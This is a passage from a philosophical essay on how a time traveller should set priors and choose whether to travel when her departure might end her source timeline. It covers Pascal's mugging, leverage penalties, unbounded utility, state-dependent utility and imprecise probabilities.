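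The rule can't hold everywhere, because if a constant of nature could take any value in a continuous range, almost every exact value must have probability zero under ordinary probability theory. The rule also requires the traveller to give some probability to every invisible demon that anyone can describe consistently, including some that threaten a great many people.

### The same answer in other words

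With Single History ruled out, the traveller might have no idea which of the other two hypotheses is true and give each a probability of 1/2. Then she notices that Ending has two variants. In one, her trip also annihilates the years from 2020 to 2040, and in the other those years stay as they were. If she now divides the probability equally among the three hypotheses, each gets 1/3, and Ending as a whole rises to 2/3. If she also splits Continuing in two, Ending returns to 1/2.

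In general, if she lists *m* variants of Ending and *n* of Continuing, equal shares give

P(Ending) = m / (m + n)

Among the models described earlier in which time travel can change history, three make Ending true, if we count conterminous hypertime, and two make Continuing true. Weighting the models equally gives Ending a probability of 3/5. But Bernstein listed three things that might happen to a growing block after a departure, all of them fatal for the people left behind. If each counts as a separate model, Ending gets 5/7. Describing one model in more detail is not evidence for Ending, so it should not raise the prior.

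Coherence doesn't prevent this, since the shares on each list add up to one. The traveller could give Ending 1/2 and each of its two variants 1/4. But someone who started from the list of three could just as coherently give each item 1/3, which makes Ending 2/3. The traveller needs a reason to start from one list rather than the other, and no known symmetry among possible laws of time travel supplies one.

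Description length handles splitting better, because it gives each variant its own weight and adds the weights, so listing a variant separately doesn't change the total. But it still depends on the language. In the earlier example, changing the language moved the probability of Ending from 0.63 to 0.18. Requiring complete independence from wording is therefore too strict, but it is reasonable to require that merely subdividing a hypothesis not make it more probable. Even this weaker requirement rules out the traveller's easiest response to her ignorance, which was to assign fifty-fifty.

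James Hawthorne and colleagues argued in 2015 that anyone who defers to known chances must also accept the Principle of Indifference, according to the post *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference*, which disagrees with them.

### Known chances and foreseeable changes of mind

David Lewis, who defended the single unalterable timeline, also formulated the rule about known chances, which he called the *Principal Principle*. If you know that the physical chance of H is *c*, and you have no information about how things turned out, your probability for H should be *c*:

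P(H | the chance of H is c) = c

Nobody knows a physical chance for Ending, but the traveller can consider laws that would supply one. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.7 to a law on which departures never end the source timeline, 0.2 to one on which they always do, and 0.1 to one on which they do so half the time. Her probability that this departure ends the source timeline should be

0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25

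The principle fixes the 0, the 1 and the 0.5, but she chooses the weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Under the principle, she also can't change the 0.5 on the grounds that the source timeline contains a great many people.

Thomas describes a case where the principle gives the wrong answer unless we restrict it. Suzy is about to toss a fair coin, and she uses the name "Topper" for whichever side will land up. She is certain that Topper will land up, but Topper is either heads or tails, and each has a one-half chance of landing up. Thomas therefore limits the principle to hypotheses stated without such names and without words like "I" and "this". The traveller faces a similar problem, because she can be certain that "the history I find myself in will exist when I look around", whatever the chance that departures end histories.

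A related constraint is the *reflection principle*, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 (Spohn 2023). It says that, supposing you will give H a certain probability tomorrow, you should give H the same probability today. Today's probability should therefore equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely you are to arrive at each.

The traveller's original figures pass this test. Before she leaves, she assigns Ending a probability of 0.2. She has a 0.7 chance of finding history altered, which would raise Ending to 2/7, and a 0.3 chance of finding it unaltered, which would lower Ending to zero. The weighted average is 0.7 × 2/7 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.2.

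Suppose instead that she expects to calm down. She knows that once she arrives in 2020 and meets some cheerful people, she will assign Ending a probability of 0.05, however the trip goes. She is equally likely to meet cheerful people there whether Ending or Continuing is true, so meeting them gives her no reason to change her probability. If she has some other good reason to assign 0.05, she should assign it before she gets into the machine.

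Spohn notes that the reflection principle holds only under restrictions, and the case of a friend the traveler leaves behind in 2040 shows why. Suppose he is sure that history can be altered and gives Ending a probability of 2/7. If he still exists the day after she leaves, he will know that Ending is false, so he can foresee that any opinion he holds then will give it probability zero. Without a restriction, the principle would require him to give it probability zero before she leaves, and he could see her off without worry. But he also has a 2/7 chance of having no opinions the next day, because he won't exist. The principle should apply only to people who are certain to exist later.

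A similar gap appears in AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that plans with a prior like Solomonoff's. Some programs in this prior stop early, as Solomonoff's do, and researchers sometimes read the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that it is just as natural to read it as total ignorance about what comes next. For the friend in 2040, the first reading is right if Ending is true. Neither reading helps the traveller, whose own observations continue on both hypotheses.

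### The mirror image

When a stranger claims that pressing a doorbell ends a populated world, somebody else can claim that failing to press it ends one. Let *p* be the probability that acting destroys a world of *N* people and *q* the probability that refraining does. Acting then has a higher expected death toll than refraining by

(p − q) × N

If *p* and *q* are equal, the threat makes no difference to what you should do, no matter how large *N* is.

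In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Pascal's Mugging*, one reader pointed out that typing the letters QWERTYUIOP might cause immense suffering outside our universe, but might equally well prevent it, so he types them without worrying. Yudkowsky asked why the two probabilities should be exactly the same. The scenarios are different, so a machine that actually calculated their probabilities would probably find a small difference.

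Whether a small difference in probability matters depends on *N*, the claimed number of victims. Suppose the doorbell claim has a probability of 10<sup>−30</sup>, its mirror image is ten per cent less probable, and ten billion people are at stake. The difference comes to 10<sup>−31</sup> × 10<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>−21</sup> expected deaths, which is too small to affect a decision. The two probabilities need to be exactly equal only when *N* is so large that even a tiny difference between them would mean many expected deaths.

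The same dispute arises over Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that you should try to believe in God even if the evidence is poor, because any positive probability of an infinite reward outweighs every finite loss. The *many-gods objection*, which The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager* traces back to Diderot, is that other gods might offer the same reward for different behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* add that the rival source of reward could instead be a machine that gives infinite pleasure to people whatever they believe. There might also be a "perverse master", the exact mirror image of Pascal's God, who punishes those who wager on him and rewards those who don't.

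In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan reports that perhaps most people consider the objection decisive, but he disputes its more ambitious form. Yudkowsky thinks the objection works against the original wager, because infinite rewards are all the same size and it is easy to argue that they cancel. Huge finite rewards are harder to dismiss, because subtracting one from another can leave a huge remainder.

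Hiller and Hasan defend cancellation for finite rewards too. In their dialogue, a stranger promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss in exchange for his wallet. A bystander suggests that one of the stranger's associates might give Pascal the same reward precisely because he refused. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the stranger keeping his promise. He had considered only the remote possibilities that favored handing over the wallet, because those were the ones the stranger mentioned. Hiller and Hasan add that the demand is suspicious, since somebody with unlimited powers would hardly need a wallet. The stranger's words may therefore be evidence against his claim.

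They don't think every small probability cancels out. A needless car journey has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the driver can't ignore the difference. Pascal also has reason to step away from a man who may be about to knock him out. The chance of a blow in any given quadrillionth of a second is minute, but moving away reduces it in every one of them and carries no comparable risk.

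The philosopher Hilary Greaves drew a similar distinction in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*. If you help a stranger across the road, you may slightly delay traffic and change which children people conceive. You have no reason to expect these effects to be better or worse than those of not helping, so Greaves thinks you may ignore them. She calls this *simple* cluelessness. *Complex* cluelessness arises when you have real reasons to expect good long-term effects and other real reasons to expect bad ones, with no clear way to weigh them, so you can't assume that they cancel.

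Unlike the doorbell, the time machine doesn't look like a case of simple cluelessness. A saved-state program needs no special instruction for a departure to end the source timeline. The opposite law, on which a history stops in 2040 unless somebody leaves it, would need an extra rule that no published model of time travel seems to contain. If the traveller gets evidence that history can be altered, it supports models in which departures do something drastic, but not models in which staying at home does. Under equal treatment, she can't assume from the start that action is the dangerous option, but she can assign the two probabilities different values once she has looked at the mechanisms.

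The constraint takes a lot of work to apply, because she has to look for the mirror image of every threat she takes seriously. She may also miss one, as Pascal did until the bystander spoke up.

### The size of the stakes

Before the first nuclear test, physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Yudkowsky uses this example in the discussion of *Pascal's Mugging* to argue that events don't become less probable by being worse. It would have been foolish for the physicists to skip the calculation and assume the answer was no just because a yes would mean so many deaths. Likewise, the traveller should not lower her prior for Ending just because it would be a catastrophe, or raise it to be on the safe side. If she wants to be cautious, she can give the deaths a lot of weight when she decides what to do, but raising the prior as well would count them twice.

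That stops seeming obviously right when the number of possible victims is large enough. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky mentions invisible demons that, if you ever say "Niblick", will torture 3↑↑↑3 people for a year somewhere you can never check. One arrow means raising to a power, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows mean raising to a power repeatedly, so 3↑↑3 is 3<sup>27</sup>, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of more than seven trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below.

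A very short program can calculate this number, so it adds little to the description length of the demon. Making the threat vastly bigger therefore hardly makes it less probable. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people in a simulation if he doesn't get it. Even if the probability that he is telling the truth were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has characters, and then a 1, the expected number of deaths would still be, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

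Ending involves much smaller numbers. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky says that a threat to a googol (10<sup>100</sup>) lives is manageable, because a story that takes more than 332 bits to state has a prior below 10<sup>−100</sup>. He expects no trouble from ordinary hypotheses about the visible universe, which has 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A timeline of ten billion people is far below that limit, and 33 bits are enough to offset it. So the traveller can keep her prior independent of the stakes without giving in to every Pascal's mugger. The difficulty returns if someone tells her that her departure will end 3↑↑↑3 timelines.

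### A penalty for controlling too many lives

The economist Robin Hanson suggested giving such claims a very low prior because a random person's claims should have little connection with what happens to huge numbers of people. Michael Vassar remarked that this was easy to prove. If 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, they can't all have sole control over one another's lives. Almost all of them must be people whose fate somebody else decides.

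*Pascal's Muggle* makes this more exact. Suppose that at most 10 people can share sole responsibility for an event, and that at most 10 such events can decide what becomes of a person. Then a randomly chosen person has a chance of at most

10 × 10 / X = 100 / X

of being in a position to decide the fate of X people. Yudkowsky calls this a *leverage penalty*. The expected number of lives at stake is now X × 100/X, or 100, before we count anything else against the story, and the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

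The penalty can force someone to reject good evidence. Yudkowsky imagines that the mugger tears open the sky to display his powers, and that the victim still refuses to believe him because no experience could outweigh a prior of one in a googolplex. Then a physicist discovers simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. The victim has to reject these too, because if they are right, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, which would give people alive now enormous leverage.

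Yudkowsky found a partial remedy. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, the probability that he is honest rises from 1/X to 10<sup>9</sup>/X. Multiplying this by X lives gives a billion expected lives, so the victim hands over the five dollars while remaining almost certain that the mugger is lying. The decision now depends on the strength of the evidence rather than the number of lives claimed. Yudkowsky finds this suspiciously clever, and says that if he saw a hole in the sky, he would question whether his prior had been sensible.

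At realistic scales, evidence can overcome the penalty. If about 100 billion humans have decided the fate of 10<sup>80</sup> future centuries of life, the prior for being one of those humans is around 10<sup>−68</sup>. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, which he thinks you get by looking around the room and seeing that you live on Earth.

How much the penalty counts against Ending depends on whether we apply the formula or the argument behind it. If the source timeline has ten billion people, applying the formula means multiplying the weight of Ending by 100/10<sup>10</sup>. The traveller's odds of Ending to Continuing then fall from 2:5 to about 1:250 million, and she can leave with a clear conscience.

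But the argument doesn't support that calculation. Her friends and the rest of the source timeline exist on Continuing as well as on Ending, and on both hypotheses only one person steps out of the machine. Her position is about equally rare either way, so its rarity is no evidence against Ending. (Under SSA, the people born after 2040 on Continuing even tilt the odds slightly towards Ending, as before.)

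The doorbell case is different because its victims are invented along with the threat. Suppose everybody presses a doorbell once, and each press ends a separate hidden world of ten billion people. Then people who press doorbells are outnumbered ten billion to one. If there are no hidden worlds, someone who presses doorbells is ordinary. Finding that you are such a person therefore favours there being no hidden worlds by a factor of about ten billion, in addition to the complexity penalty for the stranger's extra law. A leverage penalty guards well against imaginary populations, but it does not protect someone who may be about to end a population she has lived among.

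This defence depends on SSA, because under SIA the hidden victims raise the weight of the stranger's hypothesis by as much as the rarity of your position lowers it. One commenter observed that Solomonoff induction would have to change to accept the doomsday argument before it could include Hanson's idea. Yudkowsky worried that the penalty might imply something crazy about problems of this kind.

Some threats avoid the penalty. A commenter proposed a mugger who threatens to create a factory farm of 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs. If pigs can suffer but you could not have found yourself being one, the pigs add to the stakes without making your position rarer. Another reader proposed a mugger who threatens to kill a single giant mind whose death would be as bad as 3↑↑↑↑3 human deaths.

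A penalty without Hanson's argument is simply a refusal to believe in large numbers. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal tries it, giving a promise of *x* days of bliss the probability

1 / (10<sup>6</sup> × (x + 1,000))

so that the expected reward is always less than a millionth of a day. The stranger replies that 2<sup>x</sup> colleagues are silently making the same promise, and the expected reward becomes unlimited again. Pascal puts 2<sup>x</sup> into his formula in place of *x*, which works, but he has to admit that his only reason for doing so is to keep his wallet.

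A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, defends this sort of stubbornness as the most promising way to justify refusing a mugger. It concedes that someone whose prior falls as the stakes rise should still take some long shots, and that evidence might one day show that our actions have very large effects.

### When the expected value has no answer

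Hanson's penalty also does not by itself keep the total number of expected lives finite. Suppose that for every number N there is a mugger who offers to save N lives, and that each offer has a probability of 1/N. Each offer then contributes one expected life, so the total is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore recommends multiplying Hanson's penalty by a complexity penalty. If the complexity weights add up to at most one, so do the expected lives.

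Without some such restriction, the problem extends far beyond muggers. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), the mathematician Peter de Blanc considers an agent that gives some positive probability to every environment a computer can simulate. The agent's *utility function* assigns each possible sequence of its perceptions a number for how good it is. De Blanc proves that if these numbers have no upper limit, and a program can find sequences above any given level, the expected utility of every plan is either infinite or undefined. If the numbers have no lower limit either, the expected utility of every plan is undefined.

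The proof compares how fast values can grow with how fast probabilities can shrink. List all computer programs in order, and let B(*j*) be the largest number that any of the first *j* programs prints before stopping. No computer can calculate B, and for any function that a computer *can* calculate, B overtakes it infinitely often. Now take an environment that runs the winning program among the first *j* and delivers at least B(*j*) units of utility. De Blanc assumes that a computer can calculate a lower limit, 1/r(*j*), for the prior of such an environment. Since B(*j*) is at least r(*j*) infinitely often,

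utility × probability ≥ B(j) × 1/r(j) ≥ 1

for infinitely many environments, and the sum never settles down. De Blanc's earlier *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) has a companion result, that a utility function which a computer can calculate has finite expected values under such priors only if it is bounded.

The 2009 theorem doesn't strictly cover the traveller, because it concerns agents who value only their own perceptions, and she cares about people she will never perceive again. De Blanc calls the restriction to perceptions perhaps his most questionable assumption, since it is like caring about your perception of your family rather than about your family. He says his result doesn't apply to preferences like hers but may extend to some of them. It probably extends to hers if she minds each extra death equally, because a short program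 can produce B(*j*) hidden victims as easily as B(*j*) units of visible pleasure, and the comparison of growth rates is the same.

De Blanc also lists some possible solutions, such as considering fewer hypotheses, but thinks the simplest may be to put an upper limit on utility. Beyond some point, further deaths would then hardly matter. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) avoids this by using *hyperreal numbers*, which include infinite quantities of different sizes. If heaven is worth *kω*, where ω is a particular infinite number, then a probability *p* of getting there is worth *pkω*, and halving the probability halves the value.

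This makes it possible to compare infinite prospects that ordinary arithmetic treats alike. But *pkω* is still larger than any finite number, however small *p* is, so a one in 10<sup>300</sup> chance of an infinite disaster would outweigh the three hundred people in the factory.

### Three priors compared

The comparison assumes that history can be altered, so only Ending and Continuing remain. The stakes penalty is the crude version, which starts from description length and multiplies the weight of any hypothesis that puts X people's fate in one person's hands by 100/X. None of the three priors passes every test. Description length has the least serious failures, but under it Ending could be anywhere from unlikely to more likely than not. The penalty gives a reassuring answer only because it is applied without regard to Hanson's reason for it.

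| Constraint | Equal shares | Description length | Penalty on large stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Passes if the list is finite | Passes after rescaling | Passes after rescaling |
| No zeros | Passes only for hypotheses on the list | Passes for whatever a program can express | Passes in name, but some priors are too small for any evidence to overcome |
| Independence from wording | Fails when someone splits a hypothesis | Survives splitting, but depends on the language | Depends on the language and on who counts as a person |
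| Known chances, no foreseeable change of mind | Fails if a known chance isn't even | Passes if the laws include their chances | Fails, since it lowers even a known chance of one half |
| Acting and refraining | Passes if the list includes both claims | Roughly passes, since the two programs may differ by a few bits | Roughly passes, and makes any difference harmless |
| Independence from the stakes | Passes | Passes, at the risk of a Pascal's mugging | Fails |
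| Resulting probability of Ending | 1/2, 3/5, 2/3 or 5/7, depending on the list | 0.18 or 0.63 in the two example languages | About 2 or 17 in a billion in the same languages |

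## How should the agent choose, given the prior?

Description length gave Ending a probability of 0.18 in one example language and 0.63 in another. Whether this difference matters to the traveller's choice depends on how much good the trip would do and how bad it would be to end the source timeline. None of the works discussed here combines the probability of Ending with these stakes, but ordinary expected-value reasoning is enough to do so.

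### The break-even probability

Let *W* be the value of the new timeline, and *S* the value the source timeline would have had after 2040. Let *K* be the extra wrong of killing the people in it, beyond the good years they lose. Let *p* be the probability of Ending, given that history can be altered at all. Under Single History the trip changes nothing, so that possibility favours neither going nor staying.

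Count staying at home as zero. If she goes and Continuing is true, the world gains W. If she goes and Ending is true, it gains W and loses S + K. The trip is therefore worth

(1 − p) × W + p × (W − S − K) = W − p(S + K)

This is positive as long as *p* is below

W / (S + K)

which is the break-even probability. Suppose W and S are both 100 and K is 300. The break-even probability is then 100/400, or 0.25.

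It is easy to forget that the 0.25 threshold applies to the probability of Ending given that history can be altered. Her original priors were 0.2 for Ending, 0.5 for Continuing and 0.3 for Single History. If she compares 0.2 with 0.25, she will go. But once she sets Single History aside, the probability of Ending is 2/7, or about 0.29, so she should stay. The original priors give the same answer when she calculates the expected value of going. She has a 0.7 chance of gaining 100 and a 0.2 chance of losing 400, so the expected value is 70 − 80, or −10.

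The table compares this case with two others, using the two probabilities from description length as well as 2/7.

| Ethical view | Break-even probability | p = 0.18 | p = 2/7 | p = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W = S = 100, K = 0 | 1 | Go | Go | Go |
| W = S = 100, K = 300 | 0.25 | Go | Stay | Stay |
| Newly created lives count for nothing, so W = 0 | 0 | Stay | Stay | Stay |

In the top and bottom rows, the work on the prior does not change the choice. Someone who thinks one population can make up for another should go unless Ending is certain, and someone who gives no weight to newly created lives should stay unless Ending is impossible.

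Both views have odd consequences. On the first, the traveller should make the trip even if there was never a fire. If Continuing is true, every departure adds a populated timeline, and if Ending is true, it replaces one timeline with another just as good. A conscientious traveller would therefore travel almost constantly.

Anyone who holds the second view has to specify whose lives count as new. Bernstein points out a similar difficulty for *moral actualism*, the view that we should judge an act only by its effects on people who actually exist at some time. When a trip changes history, "the actual world" could mean the world before the traveller arrives or the world afterwards. If it means the world before, the people of the new timeline don't count. If it means the world afterwards, they count once she has made the trip, and she may end up approving of a trip she was right to condemn.

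### How bad is the killing?

Two forum commenters discussing the saved-state program disagreed about K. One in effect set it at zero, arguing that the traveller should estimate the well-being in each future and choose the future with the larger total. This commenter accepted the implication that destroying a universe on a whim is no worse than declining on a whim to create one.

The other commenter gave a large negative value to the death of anyone who doesn't want to die, and compared two futures. In one, a billion people die in a nuclear war. In the other, the war never happens, but a computer erases six billion people. Human history continues for another 10<sup>20</sup> years in both. To be preferable, the second future would have to be enough better in the long run to outweigh five billion additional deaths. The commenter felt no matching duty to bring the people of the new timeline into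 existence.

This comparison is too favorable to time travel. The second commenter wanted to count everything the simulating computer ever calculates. If the six billion are the survivors of the war, the computer has already calculated the deaths of the other billion, and loading an earlier state doesn't undo them. By that standard, the trip adds six billion deaths without canceling any.

A third commenter thought that replacing people is a loss whatever causes it, so a natural "time storm" that reset history would be as bad as a traveller resetting it. On this view, K measures how bad the deaths are, and the traveller has as much reason to stop a colleague's trip as to cancel her own. If K instead measures how wrong it is to kill, she has more reason to cancel her own.

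### What does the trip achieve if Continuing is true?

If Continuing is true, the three hundred workers still died in the fire in the source timeline, and their children still grow up without them. Three hundred people like them survive in the new timeline, but a traveller who wanted to rescue the original workers has succeeded only if the survivors count as the same people.

*Exterminous Hypertime* is more encouraging, because it treats the workers at later hypertimes as the same people. Effingham distinguishes what people should expect in the history they are living through from what they should *hyperexpect* in their lives at later hypertimes. Both should influence their decisions. A worker's daughter in 2040 should not expect her father to come back, but she can hyperexpect a childhood with him if the traveller goes.

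On that model, however, the trip doesn't bring a whole timeline into being. T2 would have existed anyway, as a repeat of T1, so the trip adds only the difference between the altered history and the repeat. The same is true of Deutsch's parallel universes, since the trip doesn't create the universe in which it arrives. Let *C* be what the trip adds if Continuing is true, and keep W for what it adds if Ending is true. The trip is then worth

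(1 − p) × C + p × (W − S − K)

and, provided that S + K is larger than W, the break-even probability becomes

C / (C + S + K − W)

If C equals W, this is the earlier formula. But suppose the altered history is only slightly better than the repeat, so that C is 1, while W and S are still 100 and K is still 300. The break-even probability drops from 0.25 to 1/301, or about 0.003. The traveller therefore has to ask which version of Continuing she believes in, as well as how probable it is. (If the altered history repeats for ever, even a small improvement adds up without limit, and the calculation runs into the usual trouble with infinite values.)

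The same formula applies to Bernstein's driver, who could go back and save the child. Suppose the two histories differ only by the child's life, and the trip kills eight billion people if Ending is true. If the driver counts only the child's life as the gain on Continuing, the trip is justified only if the probability of Ending is below about one in eight billion. A driver who thinks that people survive as near copies can set K close to zero and keep Bernstein's conclusion that the trip is a duty.

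### The risk of a worse history

The traveller also doesn't know how good the new timeline will be. Bernstein discusses this as the *Argument from Moral Risk*. Some historians think that more people would have died in the Second World War if someone had removed Hitler from power earlier. We know how the past turned out but can only guess at the alternatives, so perhaps nobody should change it.

Bernstein replies that we are equally ignorant when we remove a dictator today, and that this ignorance doesn't make removing him wrong. In the formula, W is an average over the ways the new history might go. Uncertainty alone doesn't lower that average, since the new history could also turn out better than expected.

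But removing a dictator today replaces one unknown future with another, whereas the traveller already knows that her civilisation survived from 2020 to 2040. The new timeline has to get through those twenty years again. If each year carries a one in a thousand chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation, the chance of at least one in twenty years is 1 − 0.999<sup>20</sup>, or about 2 per cent. This reduces the expected value of everything after 2040 in the new timeline by about 2 per cent. Saving three hundred lives would not make up for this if billions of people depend on those later years.

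### Same choices, different probabilities

One tradition in decision theory uses bets to explain what a probability like the traveller's *p* means. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) quotes a passage in which Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of subjective probability theory, held that the conditions under which someone would bet on an event reveal how probable that person thinks it is. But nobody in the traveller's timeline could ever settle a bet on Ending, and the only thing she can really stake is the source timeline itself, by making the trip.

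Her willingness to go doesn't reveal how probable she thinks Ending is. Suppose one traveller gives Ending a probability of 0.01 and values the loss at 1,000, while another gives it a probability of 0.1 and values the loss at 100. Each has an expected loss of 10, so both will go whenever the new timeline is worth more than 10. If the source timeline had twice as many people, both would double their estimate of the loss and still agree, so an observer could never tell from their choices which of them thought Ending more probable.

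Economists call the general difficulty the problem of *state-dependent utility*. Take someone who gives each possible state of the world *s* a probability p(s) and gives outcomes a utility u. Now choose any other probabilities q(s), as long as none of the probabilities involved is zero, and multiply the utility of everything that happens in state *s* by p(s)/q(s). Then

q(s) × [p(s) / q(s)] × u = p(s) × u

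so every option has the same expected utility as before, and both descriptions predict the same choices.

For example, suppose a man doesn't mind whether he gets a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it stays dry. If a dollar is worth the same to him in either weather, his probability of rain is 1/2. But if a dollar is worth only half as much to him in dry weather, his probability of rain is 1/3, since 1/3 × 1 equals 2/3 × 1/2. The usual remedy is to assume that a dollar is worth the same in every state. Baccelli stresses that people's choices can't show whether this assumption is true.

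Evidence may seem to lead the two travellers to different choices. Suppose physicists get a result that is ten times as likely if Ending is true as if Continuing is true. The first traveller's odds go from 1:99 to 10:99, so her probability rises to about 0.09 and her expected loss to about 92. The second's odds go from 1:9 to 10:9, so his probability rises to about 0.53 and his expected loss to about 53. If the new timeline is worth 70, she now stays and he goes.

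But we can restore the match by making the second traveller's values stranger. Suppose he counts the new timeline as worth only 0.1 × W if Ending is true and 1.1 × W if Continuing is true. The two travellers then make the same choice about the trip before and after the physicists' result, and would do so given any other evidence. To rule out such values, we have to assume that a life in the new timeline matters equally whether or not some other history has stopped. Most people would probably agree, since the people there are equally real either way. But this is a moral assumption, and without it nobody can infer the first traveller's beliefs from her choices.

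She may also know what she believes and values without it. The draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that two descriptions of a person can imply the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent, if they assign that person very different degrees of belief. On this view, there is a fact about whether the traveller thinks Ending is improbable and dreadful or fairly probable and merely bad, even if none of her choices would show it.

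### Asking about bets instead

Another response is to decide which bets to take without assigning a probability to the claim. Some forum writers suggest that for ordinary questions, such as whether it will rain, a probability is just the odds at which you would bet either way. For stranger questions, they would rather know exactly what the bet is than assign a probability.

Money is a poor stake even for some ordinary questions. You might prefer a bet that gives you one dollar if there is no hyperinflation to one that gives you ten dollars if there is. Ten dollars would buy almost nothing under hyperinflation, so your preference doesn't show that you think hyperinflation is improbable.

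Pleasant experiences are a better stake, but they bring in new questions of value. Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, forgets each waking. Each time she wakes, she can choose to have a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads, or to have one if a random number between 0 and 1 comes out below *r*. If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, the options are equally good when

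1/2 = (1/2 × r) + (1/2 × 2r)

so *r* is 1/3. If two identical experiences are worth no more than one, all that matters is whether she gets at least one piece, and the condition is

1/2 = (1/2 × r) + (1/2 × [1 − (1 − r)<sup>2</sup>])

which makes *r* about 0.38. Her "probability" of heads therefore depends on what she thinks of repeated experiences.

A third kind of stake is a happy planet that appears somewhere far away and has no effect on anything else. We could ask the traveller whether she would rather have the planet appear if Ending is true or have it appear if a random number is below 0.2. Nobody has to find out whether the planet appeared, so the question makes sense even for a hypothesis that she can't verify. But if Continuing is true, there is already another timeline full of people. Someone who thinks that extra happy lives matter less when more of them already exist will care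 more about the planet if Ending is true, so her answer will make Ending look more probable than she thinks it is.

Supporters of this approach conclude that for some questions we should give up on probabilities and ask which action leads to a better world. That would be enough for the traveller's immediate decision about whether to go. She only has to judge whether p(S + K) is more or less than W, and she could do that without separating *p* from the loss.

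Critics answer that people ought to have reasons for betting as they do. If a friend says there is a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot is in the next room, the friend is mistaken about what is in the room, and the bad odds only result from that mistake. The traveller has a practical reason to agree. When physicists rule out one of the models, she has to know how much of her worry came from that model's probability and how much from the horror of what it would mean.

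### Probability as a measure of caring

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, goes further in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*. He lists four things that the probability of a possible world might be:

- how strongly you believe that this world is the only real one
- how strongly you believe that you are in this world, if all possible worlds are real
- how real the world is, if some worlds are more real than others
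- how much you care about the world, if all of them are real

All four leave something arbitrary, because a prior is supposed to represent complete ignorance, but any particular prior contains information that has to come from somewhere. Wei Dai leans towards the last, arguing that people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

Some defenders of the many-worlds interpretation similarly treat quantum probabilities as how much a rational person should care about each future branch. But they have equations that assign a weight to every branch, while the traveller has no such equations for Ending and Continuing.

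If Wei Dai is right, departures end timelines in some worlds but not in others, and people exactly like the traveller are deciding in all of them. Her probability of 2/7 for Ending then means that she gives two sevenths of her concern to the worlds where it is true, not that she is uncertain whether departures end timelines.

A reader objected that this would license wishful thinking, because if our preferences alone determine the weights, we could choose to care only about worlds in which everything turns out well. Wei Dai replied that we don't care only about those worlds, and that we want to make the others better too. He asked whether the reader, if convinced that all possible worlds are real, would put all his money into lottery tickets. The reader agreed that this was a good point, and recalled that he had tried wishful thinking when younger and found that it didn't work.

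That kind of experience can't protect the traveller from wishful thinking about Ending, because she would never see it proved wrong. She could decide to care only about worlds where Continuing is true, leave in 2040 and never be disappointed. Only her concern for her friends stands in the way. On Wei Dai's view, lowering the probability of Ending to one in a thousand means giving her friends almost no weight in the worlds where they are in danger. She might be ashamed to admit to that, even if she were willing to call the danger improbable.

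A commenter raises another objection in a discussion of *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*. The commenter asks whether someone who cares only about universes where God exists must give God's existence a probability of one, and what this would mean if our universe turned out to have no God. Another participant suggests that probabilities and values are made of "the same kind of stuff", and that the point was never to replace truth with caring. The first commenter's worry still seems right to anyone who thinks only one possible world is real.

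### When the prior is a range

Perhaps the traveller shouldn't have an exact probability. *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes a stranger who takes three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next thing will be toothpaste looks silly, and many philosophers would give a range instead, such as 10 to 80 per cent.

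The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives another reason for using ranges. Suppose you know that the players in one tennis match are evenly matched, and you know nothing about the players in another. You would give each player a probability of one half of winning, but it seems reasonable to bet only on the first match. The traveller's information about Ending is much more like your information about the second match.

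Suppose her range for *p* is 0.05 to 0.6, W = S = 100 and K = 300, so the break-even probability is 0.25. The trip is worth 100 − 400*p*, which is 80 at the bottom of the range and −140 at the top, while staying is worth zero throughout. The rules in the table disagree here, but they would all give the same answer if the break-even probability lay outside the range.

| Rule | How it judges the trip | Verdict |
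|---|---|---|
| Cautious (Γ-maximin) | By its lowest expected value, −140 | Stay |
| Optimistic (Γ-maximax) | By its highest expected value, 80 | Go |
| Midpoint | At p = 0.325, where it is worth −30 | Stay |
| Weighted mix (Hurwicz) | By an average of −140 and 80 | Go if the weight on 80 is above about 0.64 |
| Permissive (E-admissibility or maximality) | By whether it is best, or at least not beaten throughout, somewhere in the range | Either is allowed |
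| Indeterminacy | As if one probability in the range were correct, with no fact about which | No fact about whether she may go |

The two permissive rules, maximality and E-admissibility, can differ when there are more than two options. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* explains that under maximality, you prefer one option to another only if it has a higher expected value on every probability in the range. You may then choose any option unless you prefer a specific alternative to it. E-admissibility is stricter and allows only options that have the highest expected value on at least one probability in the range.

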